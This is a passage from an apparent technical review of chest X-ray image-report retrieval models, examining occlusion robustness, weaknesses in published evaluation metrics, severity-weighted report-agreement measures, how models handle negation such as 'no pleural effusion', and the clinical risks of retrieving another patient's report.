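Deanda and colleagues also covered a randomly placed part of each X-ray and repeated the search, at eight levels from 0% to 81% of the image. Recall@5, in percent, fell as follows:

| Area covered | CXR-CLIP | CXR-RePaiR | MedCLIP | General CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.56 | 14.76 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
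| 0.25% | 47.26 | 14.54 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 46.92 | 13.69 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| 4% | 43.47 | 13.35 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| 9% | 37.42 | 10.24 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 20.41 | 5.43 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 49% | 5.94 | 1.36 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 81% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

CXR-CLIP and CXR-RePaiR each lost about a tenth of their recall when 4% of the image was covered. When a quarter was covered, CXR-CLIP lost 58% of its recall and CXR-RePaiR lost 63%. General CLIP stayed near chance throughout, and every model was slightly below chance when 81% of the image was covered.

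MedCLIP's recall started close to chance, so it had little room to fall when part of the image was covered. It fell by only 39% with a quarter of the image covered, and Deanda and colleagues see this flatter curve as a sign of possible robustness. After subtracting the 0.50% that random picks would score, however, MedCLIP kept 33% of its advantage, compared with 41% for CXR-CLIP and 35% for CXR-RePaiR. With 1% of the image covered, MedCLIP's recall rose from 1.19% to 1.30%, a difference of two X-rays out of 1,770, which Deanda and colleagues suggest might be because a small patch reduces noise.

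The study concludes that none of the models is robust. The evidence is weaker at higher levels of coverage, because a patch over a quarter of the chest can hide the finding described in the report, and no model could be expected to find it. Losses are modest at 1% and 4%. The test also did not record what the models returned in place of the right report, and recall falls by the same amount whether the replacement is equivalent or describes a different disease.

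### Easier tests under the same names

Some of the highest published scores come from much easier tests. Samanta reports a Recall@5 of 0.956, but counts a query as successful if any of the first five cases shares a positive label with it. If a fraction *p* of the gallery shares a positive label with the query, random picks succeed with probability 1 - (1 - *p*)<sup>5</sup>. At *p* = 0.18, that is 63%, the same score Samanta's system achieved when it searched with the image alone.

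The 0.956 score came from embeddings that average an X-ray with its impression, so the test queries appear to have included the radiologist's conclusion, which does not exist when a new X-ray arrives. The 2,696 image-impression pairs also came from at most 2,000 studies, so some queries could match another view from the same examination, with an identical impression.

Liang and colleagues tested three models on 400 Open-I pairs, half normal and half abnormal. They report that all three, including general CLIP, had a Precision@10 of 1.000 when retrieving reports from X-rays. These figures can't be the share of retrieved results with the right label, because CLIP's first result had the wrong label for 9.5% of queries. That would limit its Precision@5 to 0.981, but they report 1.000. The scores are consistent with counting a query as correct if any of the first *K* results has the right label.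 With two equally common labels, random picks would meet that standard for 97% of queries at *K* = 5 and 99.9% at *K* = 10.

A model can score well on Liang and colleagues' exact-pair test without connecting X-rays to text. They average each X-ray's embedding with its report's, so the correct entry already includes the query image's embedding, and a model can find it by matching the image alone. General CLIP ranked the correct entry first for 83.8% of the X-rays in this test, although it did no better than chance in the test by Deanda and colleagues.

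### Labels that software extracts from reports

Even a sound label-based test depends on the accuracy of its labels. Elallaf and colleagues note that two programs, CheXpert and NegBio, derived the MIMIC-CXR labels from the radiology reports. The labels therefore record what a radiologist wrote, and a nodule that the radiologist left out has no label even if it is visible on the image.

If a program assigns 98% of labels correctly and its errors are independent, about a quarter of reports will have at least one of their 14 labels wrong. Real errors, however, are not independent. If the software misses a negation, as MedCLIP's label extraction sometimes did, it could put a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" in the effusion class, and a system that returned that sentence for a patient with an effusion would get credit. If the same software also labelled the training data, the model may have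 learned that mistake and would score higher for repeating it.

Blank labels matter more because they fill most of the label slots in MIMIC-CXR. Erez and colleagues score a search for "no effusion" in two ways. Their main rule accepts any image whose report does not say an effusion is present, since researchers often read reports that way when they assemble a study group. Their strict rule accepts only a confirmed absence. By their label counts, the main rule accepts 88% of label slots on average across findings, and the strict rule accepts under 5%. A system that ignored the word "no" could therefore score well or badly depending on which rule is used. They report both results and warn that the main rule may overstate how well a model handles negation.

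Results from different papers are also hard to compare. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* finds that some researchers use the CheXpert program while others use the newer CheXbert, and that some score all 14 labels while others score only five.

### Measuring how well two reports agree

A more direct test would compare the retrieved report with the patient's own report, finding by finding. The cosine similarity of the two reports' embeddings is a poor substitute because it compresses clinical distinctions into one number for the whole report, as *QureRadEmbed* (2026) points out. Researchers who build report-writing systems have developed several alternatives.

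RadGraph F1 turns each report into a graph, with clinical entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering*, it averages two F1 scores, one for nodes that match in text and type, and one for edges that match in type and in both endpoints. Every mismatch has the same weight, so a missed pneumothorax lowers the score no more than a missed bone spur.

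RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with three other similarity measures in a formula that its developers fitted to radiologists' error counts. It estimates the number of errors, so a lower score is better.

*GREEN* (2024) uses a language model to list the errors in a report and classify each as significant or insignificant. The errors fall into six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that is not in the reference, and an omitted comparison. The prompt, reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), also includes the instruction to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". This instruction conflicts with the first two categories, because false and missing findings appear in only one of the reports.

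Two measures from 2026 grade severity more finely. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) weights each abnormal finding by its urgency and the patient's age and reason for examination. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extracts normal as well as abnormal findings, matches them between the reports and assigns each error to one of four levels of significance.

To validate such a measure, researchers ask radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports and then compute Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the measure ranks the reports exactly as the radiologists do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings put 80% of all pairs of reports in the same order.

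| Measure | ReXVal (retrieved reports) | RadEvalExpert (generated reports) |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.18 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61 to 0.71 | – |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ranges come from Baharoon and colleagues, who split ReXVal into four groups of 50 reports and compared each measure with the number of significant errors. The RadMatch figure for ReXVal covers all 200 reports and all errors. Measured the same way, agreement between radiologists is 0.81. The first three values in the last column come from Xu and colleagues, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. RadCliQ's low scores are odd because it agreed best with radiologists in earlier comparisons, according to the review of report generation. Xu and colleagues warn that such scores vary with software details.

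ReXVal is the more relevant of the two benchmarks for retrieval, because its candidate reports came from a search of MIMIC-CXR's training set. But ReXVal selected them by comparing them with the correct report, which no real system has. A search that starts from an X-ray will return worse matches. GREEN's fall from above 0.6 to 0.18 on generated reports suggests that a measure validated on near-matches may fail on poorer ones.

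RadMatch performed better, though most of that may be due to the language model it uses. When Corbière and colleagues prompted the same model to count significant errors directly, its counts agreed with radiologists' about as well (0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert). The advantage of RadMatch's more elaborate procedure is that a person can check each error. Radiologists who did so for 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but accepted only 75 of the 100 it had labeled significant.

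### Agreement measures applied to retrieval

Several groups have already used such measures on retrieved reports. The X-REM paper reports a RadGraph F1 of 0.133 for X-REM's impressions and 0.090 for CXR-RePaiR's, an improvement of almost half, and X-REM also scored better on RadCliQ. Yet radiologists who graded impressions from both systems found serious errors almost equally often in each. The study was small, but it is the most direct comparison available, and it is evidence against the assumption that a retrieval system with better scores makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

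Sloan and colleagues report RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ for STAR3 together with exact-pair recall. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RadIR*, go further and score the whole ranked list. They define the relevance of a result as its agreement with the query's own report, according to a measure called RaTEScore, and give more credit to relevant results near the top:

$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}K=\frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{DCG@}K\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

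Exact-pair Recall@5 and nDCG@5 can rank the same models differently. When RadIR tested retrieving reports from X-rays, MedCLIP found the exact matching report in its top five results less often than PMC-CLIP, a model trained on figures from medical articles (0.19% against 0.31%). But MedCLIP had a higher nDCG@5 (58.2% against 51.0%), so by this measure its results were closer in content to the right report.

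RaTEScore is an imperfect standard, with a tau between 0.39 and 0.57 in Baharoon and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues also used RaTEScore to train RadIR, so their model had an advantage when they tested it on the same measure.

### What a severity-weighted score would need

CRIMSON shows how a score could account for severity. An urgent finding has a weight *w* of 1, a non-urgent finding that would change treatment 0.5, a minor finding 0.25 and an expected finding 0. A correctly matched finding adds its full weight to the score. If its details contain errors, it adds only *w*²/(*w* + *E*), where *E* is the total penalty for those errors. Each significant error, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to *E*. The program then subtracts the weights of all false findings, divides by the total weight of the findings in the patient's own report, and compresses negative results so that they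 stay above -1.

Applied to the invented list above, where the effusion has a weight of 0.5, this gives:

| Rank | What is wrong | CRIMSON score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1.00 |
| 2 | False tension pneumothorax | -0.33 |
| 3 | Wrong side | 0.50 |
| 4 | Nothing | 1.00 |
| 5 | Missed effusion | 0.00 |

The scores distinguish the dangerous report from the incomplete one, which neither Recall@5 nor Precision@5 could do. But their average is 0.43, and an average can hide one dangerous result among several good ones, so a safety test would also have to report the worst result in the top *K*. It would need the unnormalised total too, because nDCG divides that total by the highest one the gallery allows. If a gallery has no suitable report, a system can still score a perfect 1 by returning the least bad reports. The standard formula also requires relevance values that are never negative, so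 CRIMSON's scores, which can be negative, would have to be adjusted first.

CRIMSON ignores normal findings, which is a drawback for retrieval. If the patient has a pneumothorax, a report that says "no pneumothorax" gets the same score as one that doesn't mention it, although the explicit denial is more likely to mislead. RadMatch records when a report denies a finding that is present. It also treats a missing "no pulmonary embolism" as critical when the clinician ordered the scan to look for one. The severity of an error has to depend on wording too. *ReEvalMed* (2025) counts changing a "mildly enlarged" heart to a "severely enlarged" one as a significant error, but not changing "severe" to "moderate-to-severe".

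Any such score needs a baseline that ignores the image, because a system that always returned a normal report could score very well on an archive of mostly healthy patients. Corbière and colleagues compared ten report-writing models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per study, compared with 2.08 for the best model. Only three of the ten models were clearly better than the fixed report. Retrieval systems have no comparable published test.

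Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On two consumer graphics cards, RadMatch takes about 0.6 seconds per pair of chest X-ray reports when it processes many at once. Checking the first five results for each of the 1,770 X-rays in Deanda and colleagues' test would take about an hour and a half. Comparing all 994 reports with one another, as nDCG requires, would take about a week.

Deciding which errors are serious is harder. In Corbière and colleagues' study of CT reports, agreement between radiologists was 0.69 on the total number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones. A severity-weighted score would reflect that disagreement, so its developers would need to have several radiologists grade reports that a system had actually retrieved for X-rays, and to publish how much the graders differed.

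## Can training fix negation and combined findings?

Training improves searches that exclude or combine findings, but it hasn't made them reliable. On the most direct test, Erez and colleagues raised the share of correct results for queries such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia" from 20% to 42%. They got most of that improvement even when they fine-tuned the model on captions without negated findings, so the model's handling of the word "no" was only part of the problem.

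### Why "no pleural effusion" lands near "pleural effusion"

The two phrases share all their medical words, and a text encoder tends to give similar embeddings to texts with the same words. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a concept shifts its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. If the embeddings with and without "not" have equal length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95.

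Radiology reports are full of denials, so a shortage of them in the training data can't be the main reason why models trained on these reports struggle with negation. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted the most frequent reports in MIMIC-CXR's training data, and "No acute cardiopulmonary process" alone appeared 15,829 times. A shortage of denials is still a common explanation, and the training data of general models such as CLIP do contain few of them, because people write web captions about what a picture shows.

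For those models, the training loss is a more likely cause, because a model can usually match an image to its own report from other details. Negative statements also help little with matching, since they are true of so many patients. *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem in fine-tuning. When developers turn disease labels into sentences, most images match some generic negative statement, so the model learns little from those matches. It learns the disease names but gives little weight to "no".

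MedCLIP's label-based loss has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues admit that the label extraction can miss a negation. If it labels "no pleural effusion" as an effusion, the loss pulls that sentence towards X-rays that show one. Even correct extraction loses information, because a vector of ones and zeros can't distinguish a denied finding from an unmentioned one, so "no pleural effusion" and "no pneumothorax" get the same labels.

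Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that the difficulty goes deeper than any particular dataset. They consider a query for *A* without *B* and treat each concept as a separate direction in the embedding space. Let *α* be how strongly *B* appears in an image's embedding, which is zero if *B* is absent and positive otherwise. Let *β* be the query's coefficient on *B*. For two images that both show *A* and differ only in *B*, the scores differ by

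$$s(\text{without }B)-s(\text{with }B)=-\alpha\beta$$

The correct image ranks higher only if *β* is negative. But training pulls the query towards images without *B*, where *α* is zero, and this never pushes *β* below zero. Because the embedding has a fixed length, *β* = 0 matches those images best, and the two images then tie. On this account, the model can learn to ignore *B* but not to rank images with *B* lower.

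The argument is weaker for X-rays than for photographs, because it assumes that an absent thing leaves no trace in the image. That is reasonable for a photograph without a dog, but a radiologist recognises the absence of an effusion by a visible sign, the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Abbasi and colleagues worked with two radiologists to list such signs for 13 findings, including "fully expanded lungs" for no pneumothorax. A model could learn to match "no pleural effusion" to sharp angles without a negative coefficient. The derivation also covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching images and text together. Kim and colleagues argue separately that adding contradictory examples teaches a general response to "no" that isn't tied to the finding.

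The text encoder retains information about negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separated captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, using a linear boundary through the hidden states at layer 4 of three CLIP text encoders. *Similarity Is Not Logic* also concludes that the text embedding contains the negation, but that the comparison with the image does not use it. That paper compared four phrasings and found that "not a" gave the clearest signal and "no", the usual word in a radiology report, gave the weakest.

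### Tests of the word "no"

The best-known benchmark for negation is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). Most of its 79,239 examples use everyday images, and a small part uses CheXpert X-rays. In the control task, a model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". In the negation task, the choice is between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Each task has 690 questions. Accuracy fell by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH from the control task to the negation task.

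These drops are limited evidence about radiology. CONCH was built for pathology, which uses microscope images of tissue, so its result is a poor guide to chest X-ray search. The two tasks also pose different visual problems, since one requires telling an opacity from atelectasis and the other requires deciding whether an opacity is present. Some of the drop could come from that difference rather than from the word "not".

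Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, MedNeg-Bench, by keeping the X-ray and the clinical facts the same. They selected 6,965 MIMIC-CXR studies with at least two confirmed findings and three confirmed absences. For each study, they wrote four answer options that name the same three conditions but differ in which ones they affirm or deny. A language model then replaced each denial with its positive equivalent from the list made with the radiologists. A separate check of 100 questions found 95 fully consistent.

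All seven medical models, including MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T, did worse on the negated version. In the positive version the options contain different words, but in the negated version they all contain the same disease names, so a model that matches only those names has almost no basis for choosing. The gap is good evidence that the models rely on individual words. It doesn't show whether they overlook "no" or fail to attach it to the right finding, and both errors would matter in a search that combines several findings.

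The clearest evidence of affirmation bias comes from Kim and Lee. They tested three chest X-ray models with the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". For the negated prompt, the AUC is the chance that an image without the disease scores above one with it. If "no" had no effect, the scores would stay the same while the correct order reversed, and the AUC would be 1 minus the AUC for the positive prompt. On the ChestXray14 collection, the results were:

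| Model | "There is [disease]" | "There is no [disease]" | Expected if "no" had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |

KAD and MedKLIP behave almost exactly as if the negation word were missing. CARZero does better, possibly because it compares individual words with regions of the image, but it still scores below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

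Ko and Park's benchmark, CXR-Align, uses whole reports and so comes closer to searching for a report with an X-ray. They took abnormal studies from MIMIC-CXR and Open-I, chose one confirmed finding in each, and had a language model remove every sentence about it. In task A, they inserted a false denial of that finding, and the model had to prefer the original report. In task B, they left the finding out, and the model again had to prefer the original. Guessing gives 50%. The results for MIMIC-CXR were:

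| Model | A: false denial | B: omission |
|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BioViL-T | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3 | 73.6 |
| Ko and Park's baseline | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| Baseline with false denials in training | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Their full method | 96.5 | 80.1 |

CXR-CLIP ranked the original report above the false denial in 78% of cases, so more than one time in five it favored a report that explicitly contradicts the X-ray. It scored only 4.7 points higher on task A (false denials) than on task B (omissions), although a false denial is a much more serious error. The small advantage does suggest that "no" had some effect, because a model that matched only disease names should score lower on false denials than on omissions.

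Ko and Park also tested whether models could identify one finding that was present and one that was absent in the same X-ray, and counted a model as correct only if it got both right. Guessing two yes-or-no answers gets both right 25% of the time. MedCLIP scored 11.5%, CXR-CLIP 21.4% and Ko and Park's model 34.4%.

### What goes wrong in a search for "A and no B"

None of these tests involves searching a gallery with a typed phrase. CXR-Retrieve does, with 145 queries over 5,159 test images from MIMIC-CXR. Erez and colleagues kept ten of the 14 CheXpert labels, which gives 10 queries for a single finding, 45 for a pair ("edema and consolidation") and 90 for one finding without another ("edema and no consolidation"). An image counts as correct if its labels meet every condition, and an unmentioned finding counts as absent. Precision@5, in percent, was:

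| Model | "A" | "A and B" | "A and no B" | Results for "A and no B" that show both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General CLIP | 24.0 | 2.7 | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | 22.0 | 5.3 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| CXR-CLIP | 50.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| CXR-CLIP after their fine-tuning | 48.0 | 19.6 | 42.0 | 1.6 |

The last column counts images in which the wanted and the forbidden finding are both confirmed. CXR-CLIP's 90 negation queries produced 450 results, of which only 12 showed both findings. Another 90 were correct, and the other 348, or 77%, had no confirmed *A*. Erez and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to affirmation bias, but a model with that bias should return many images that show both findings.

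Half of CXR-CLIP's results had finding A when the query was "A" alone, but only 22.7% did when the query was "A and no B". Most of the problem therefore came from losing the finding the user wanted. Someone who searches for atelectasis without pneumonia will mostly see X-rays without confirmed atelectasis.

The word "no" changed CXR-CLIP's results. Both findings appeared in 11.1% of the images it returned for "A and B", but in only 2.7% of those it returned for "A and no B". BiomedCLIP's figures for the two queries are almost equal, at 5.3% and 4.9%, as expected from a model that ignores "no". General CLIP's figures are also close, but its results contain so few of the requested pairs that those matches could be due more to chance than to the query.

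A model can return few forbidden findings without understanding the exclusion. Kim and colleagues point out that the wanted and forbidden objects seldom appear together in ordinary galleries, so a model that ignores the exclusion already scores well. The same applies to MIMIC-CXR, where only 12% of the labels confirm that a finding is present.

Affirmation bias could still explain some of the 348 failures. Given a query for atelectasis without pneumonia, a model that matches the word "pneumonia" might return X-rays that show pneumonia but no atelectasis. The measure excludes these because it counts only images with both findings. Erez and colleagues could settle this by counting every result with the forbidden finding, whether or not the wanted one is present.

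Until someone does, a simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: CXR-CLIP learned from full reports and handles short, multi-part queries poorly. Its precision also fell sharply on pair queries, which contain no negation. Scarcity explains some of that drop, since half of these queries had fewer than 50 correct images in the gallery. But scarcity can't explain the negation results, because there are always at least as many images with *A* as with *A* and no *B*, and CXR-CLIP found fewer than half as many of them. When Erez and colleagues rephrased the negation queries as "an image with A but without B", CXR-CLIP's precision rose from 20.0% to 25.8% without further training.

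### Training on what a caption asserts

Erez and colleagues start from CXR-CLIP and adjust about 3 million of its 138 million parameters. They write short captions from the labels, half of them with one finding, a quarter with a pair and a quarter with a denial. Each caption gets a vector *y* with 1 for a finding it affirms, -1 for one it denies and 0 for everything it doesn't mention. The agreement between two captions, which they call the label kernel, is

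$$K(i,j)=y_i\cdot y_j$$

The score *K* adds one point for every finding that both captions affirm or both deny, and subtracts one for every contradiction. For example, "edema and no consolidation" scores *K* = 1 with "no consolidation" and *K* = -1 with "consolidation".

The kernel then determines how strongly the loss pulls image *i* towards text *j*:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\max(K_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(K_{ik},0)}$$

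They set an image's agreement with its own caption to at least 1, so every image still matches its original caption. Suppose an image's caption is "edema and no consolidation" (*K* = 2), and the batch contains "edema" and "no consolidation" (*K* = 1 each) among unrelated captions. The targets are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the unrelated captions get exactly zero. In MedCLIP's loss, by contrast, texts that don't match can receive most of the target.

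Another term in the loss pushes contradictory pairs apart. For every pair with *K* below zero, it adds a penalty proportional to the cosine similarity of the image and the text, until that similarity falls to zero. Erez and colleagues give this term a weight of 0.3 so that it stays weaker than the pull between matching pairs.

The formula misses the contradiction that matters most for these searches. "Edema and no consolidation" and "edema and consolidation" agree on one finding and conflict on the other, so *K* is 1 - 1 = 0, and the extra penalty doesn't apply. The standard part of the loss still pushes the two apart, but no harder than it pushes apart two unrelated captions. The kernel also compares only the captions, not the full set of findings in each image. If an X-ray shows both edema and consolidation but its caption says only "edema", the loss pulls the X-ray towards the false description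 "edema and no consolidation".

Fine-tuning nevertheless raised Precision@5 from 20.0% to 42.0% on negation and from 11.1% to 19.6% on pairs. The share of negation queries with at least one correct image in the first five, which Erez and colleagues call Recall@5, rose from 54% to 90%. Precision was still 41.6% on the rephrased queries, so the model had not simply memorised its training template. On single findings, precision fell from 50.0% to 48.0%, a difference of one image across ten queries with five results each.

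Their further experiments show where the gains came from:

| Fine-tuning of CXR-CLIP | "A" | "A and B" | "A and no B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| Mixed captions, standard loss | 42.0 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Mixed captions, full loss | 48.0 | 19.6 | 42.0 |
| Single findings only, full loss | 58.0 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| Pairs only, full loss | 38.0 | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Denials only, full loss | 42.0 | 20.9 | 46.7 |

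A model fine-tuned only on short captions such as "edema", none of which contained a denial, reached 34.0% on negation queries. This was a gain of 14 points, compared with 22 for the full method. CXR-CLIP's main weakness was in recognising *A* in a short query, and it seems to have learned to do this from the short captions. Including denials in the training captions added a further 8 points in the mixed version and almost 13 when every caption had one.

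There is little evidence that the model learned to combine pairs of findings. Training on single findings gave a score of 18.7% on pairs, and training on the mixed captions raised it by less than a percentage point. Training only on pairs gave the lowest score on pairs of any caption set, although Erez and colleagues write that each specialised set gives the best results on its own type of query.

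### When "not mentioned" no longer counts as absent

The 42.0% figure depends on counting a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it. Under the strict rule, which requires the report to deny the forbidden finding, Precision@5 fell to 8.6%, compared with 5.3% for the original CXR-CLIP. Precision for the first result alone was 12.6%, compared with 5.1%. Over the first five results, the improvement on the original model was a factor of 1.6 under the strict rule, down from 2.1.

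Part of the fall comes from blank labels rather than bad retrieval, so the true precision is probably much closer to 42.0% than to 8.6%. But if both figures cover the same queries, only about a fifth of the results counted as correct had a confirmed absence of the finding. That may be acceptable for a researcher who wants a rough first selection and will check the images, but not for someone who needs a control group in which nobody has pneumonia.

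### Other repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to train on reports containing false denials, called hard negatives because they differ from the true report in only one finding. On CXR-Align, this raised the accuracy of Ko and Park's baseline at rejecting false denials from 75.4% to 97.3%. But accuracy on omissions fell from 72.4% to 71.7%, and Ko and Park suspect that the model had learned to detect unnatural denials. Their suspicion is reasonable because they made the training examples and the test reports in the same way, by inserting a ready-made denial at a random point. A model could score well by detecting a sentence that looks out of place, without using the X-ray.

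Accuracy on omissions rose to 80.1% only when the training targets were also changed. The full method compares reports by wording, by extracted labels and by a graph of findings and their relations. It scores pairs below a similarity threshold as 0 and scales the rest between 0 and 1. On Open-I, accuracy on omissions rose from 62.6% to 73.8%. The improvement on omissions is better evidence of clinical learning than the 97.3%, because a report with an omission contains no odd sentence to detect.

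NAST, the method of Abbasi and colleagues, changes how much each layer of the text encoder learns. They first compare a true caption ("There is no edema") with a false one ("There is severe edema") for the same X-ray. Then they run the true caption again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and word position with the corresponding state from the false caption. If *S* is the similarity to the X-ray, the effect of that position is

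$$\text{CTE}=\frac{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{swapped}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{false}}}$$

A value near 1 means that this one replacement removes nearly all of the difference between the captions. The largest effects were in layers 0 to 3. Abbasi and colleagues rescale each layer's average effect to a weight between 0 and 1, take its square root, and multiply the layer's training updates by the result. The layer with the smallest effect therefore doesn't change.

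One study trained on 988,738 image-text pairs in which the false statements change a finding's presence, location or severity. This addresses denials such as "no large pleural effusion", which the CheXpert labels can't represent. When training started from general CLIP, accuracy at choosing the one true statement out of five to seven rose from 24.6% to 55.6%. The gap between positive and negative wording on MedNeg-Bench fell from 15.4 points to 2.8. Results on captions without negation also improved, with no sign of the trade-off reported for other methods.

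Most of NAST's gain seems to come from the data and the multiple-choice training rather than the layer weights. When Abbasi and colleagues trained NegBench's method on the same medical examples, it reached 52.1%, compared with 54.3% for NAST. Making the updates nearly equal across layers lowered NAST's score by less than two points. Results were more modest on labels assigned by experts. On 500 CheXpert studies, where the model had to choose between "There is [condition]" and "There is no [condition]", accuracy rose from 58.3% to 63.7%, which still left more than a third of the choices wrong.

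In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) adapted the CoN-CLIP training method to chest X-rays. Each training example contains two X-rays with opposite prompts, and the loss pulls each image towards its own prompt and away from the other. They froze the image encoder of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, and trained only the text encoder. Accuracy among the first ten results rose by nearly 15% on prompts with negation, compared with about 10% for ordinary contrastive fine-tuning. Accuracy on purely positive prompts fell slightly.

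This study used 230 training images and 70 test images, all from Open-I and chosen for the presence or absence of pleural effusion. Because it covers only one finding, it can't show whether the model has a known failure of this type of training. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the original CoN-CLIP model gave nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, whatever the object. A radiology model with that fault would separate "no effusion" from "effusion" but confuse "no effusion" with "no pneumothorax". Vu and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that the small dataset and single condition limit how far their results generalise.

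Kim and Lee replace contrastive training with multiple-choice questions, in which the model chooses among affirmed, denied and mixed statements about an image. On ChestXray14, CARZero's AUC for negated prompts rose from 0.429 to 0.836. On CheXpert it rose from 0.491 to 0.896, while the AUC for positive prompts fell from 0.923 to 0.896. MedKLIP's AUC for negated prompts on PadChest, a Spanish collection, rose only from 0.480 to 0.490. The method also passes each image-text pair through an extra attention module, which is slower than comparing stored embeddings. In a large archive, it would therefore suit re-ranking a short list better than the first search.

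Multiple-choice training can also weaken ordinary search. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned general CLIP on everyday images and tested it on photographs from the COCO collection. When they added multiple-choice questions to the negated captions used for training, accuracy on such questions rose from 47.3% to 54.4%. But the share of ordinary captions for which the matching photograph appeared in the first five results fell from 58.5% to 54.2%.

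### Scoring the forbidden finding separately

Kim and colleagues propose leaving the encoders as they are and changing the score. Their method splits the query into the wanted and the forbidden concept, removes the forbidden one from the text embedding, and then subtracts a penalty if that concept appears in the image:

$$s=\tilde t\cdot v-w\,p_B(v)$$

Here *t̃* is the corrected text embedding, *v* the image embedding, *p<sub>B</sub>* an estimate of how strongly *B* appears in the image, and *w* the weight of the penalty.

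They tested this on photographs that all show the wanted object, some of which also show the object the query excludes, so a model could not succeed by ignoring "no". Average precision for general CLIP rose from 63.2 to 82.8, while the best model retrained for negation reached 72.9. Search performance with ordinary captions hardly changed.

The same design would make a better radiology test than CXR-Retrieve's full gallery. If every X-ray in the gallery had confirmed atelectasis and some also had pneumonia, a search for "atelectasis and no pneumonia" would test only whether the model can exclude pneumonia, and the labels for such a gallery already exist.

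Separate scoring would still depend on how well the model recognises each finding. When the query named a single finding, half of CXR-CLIP's first five results were wrong, and the best fine-tuned version got 42% wrong. If a model's estimate of pneumonia is that unreliable, subtracting it will remove some patients who don't have pneumonia and keep some who do.

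## Does a real report about another patient help or mislead?

The human-text view relies on a radiologist having written every retrieved sentence, but the radiologist was describing another patient. Parts of an old report often fit the new patient too. The parts that don't may concern facts that no X-ray can show, such as a diagnosis made years earlier, and comparing embeddings can't expose those errors.

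### One old report, line by line

Suppose a 34-year-old woman with a fever has her first chest X-ray. It shows a small pleural effusion on the right and is otherwise normal. The system retrieves a report about a man with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, who also had an effusion. This is an invented case, but the lines are of common types:

| Line in the old report | The new patient | Risk if the line stays in her report |
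|---|---|---|
| "The effusion has decreased since the prior study." | Has no earlier X-ray | A new problem looks like one that is improving |
| "It remains moderate in size." | Small effusion | Doctors may consider draining it |
| "The fluid is on the left." | Right side | A needle could go into the wrong side |
| "A PICC ends at the cavoatrial junction." | No catheter | Her record lists a device she doesn't have |
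| "There is a 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe." | No nodule | Worry and further scans |
| "Known lymphoma." | No cancer | A false diagnosis enters her history |
| "Repeat CT in three months." | No reason for it | Needless radiation |
| "No pneumothorax." | True | None |

A PICC is a long catheter that runs from an arm vein to a point near the heart. A test that requires one shared label would count this report as relevant, although seven of its eight lines don't apply to her.

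A radiologist can check the side, the size, the catheter and the nodule against the woman's X-ray, and a better encoder could rank the report lower if they don't match. The comparison, the lymphoma and the repeat scan depend on the man's medical record, so even an encoder that captured everything visible in her X-ray could not rule them out.

Measurements are visible on an X-ray in principle, but shrinking the image can easily obscure them. *Integrating MedCLIP and Cross-Modal Fusion for Automatic Radiology Report Generation* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shrinks each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels before MedCLIP encodes it. If the original covers 40 cm, each pixel spans about 1.8 mm, so a 7 mm nodule and a 9 mm nodule differ by about one pixel.

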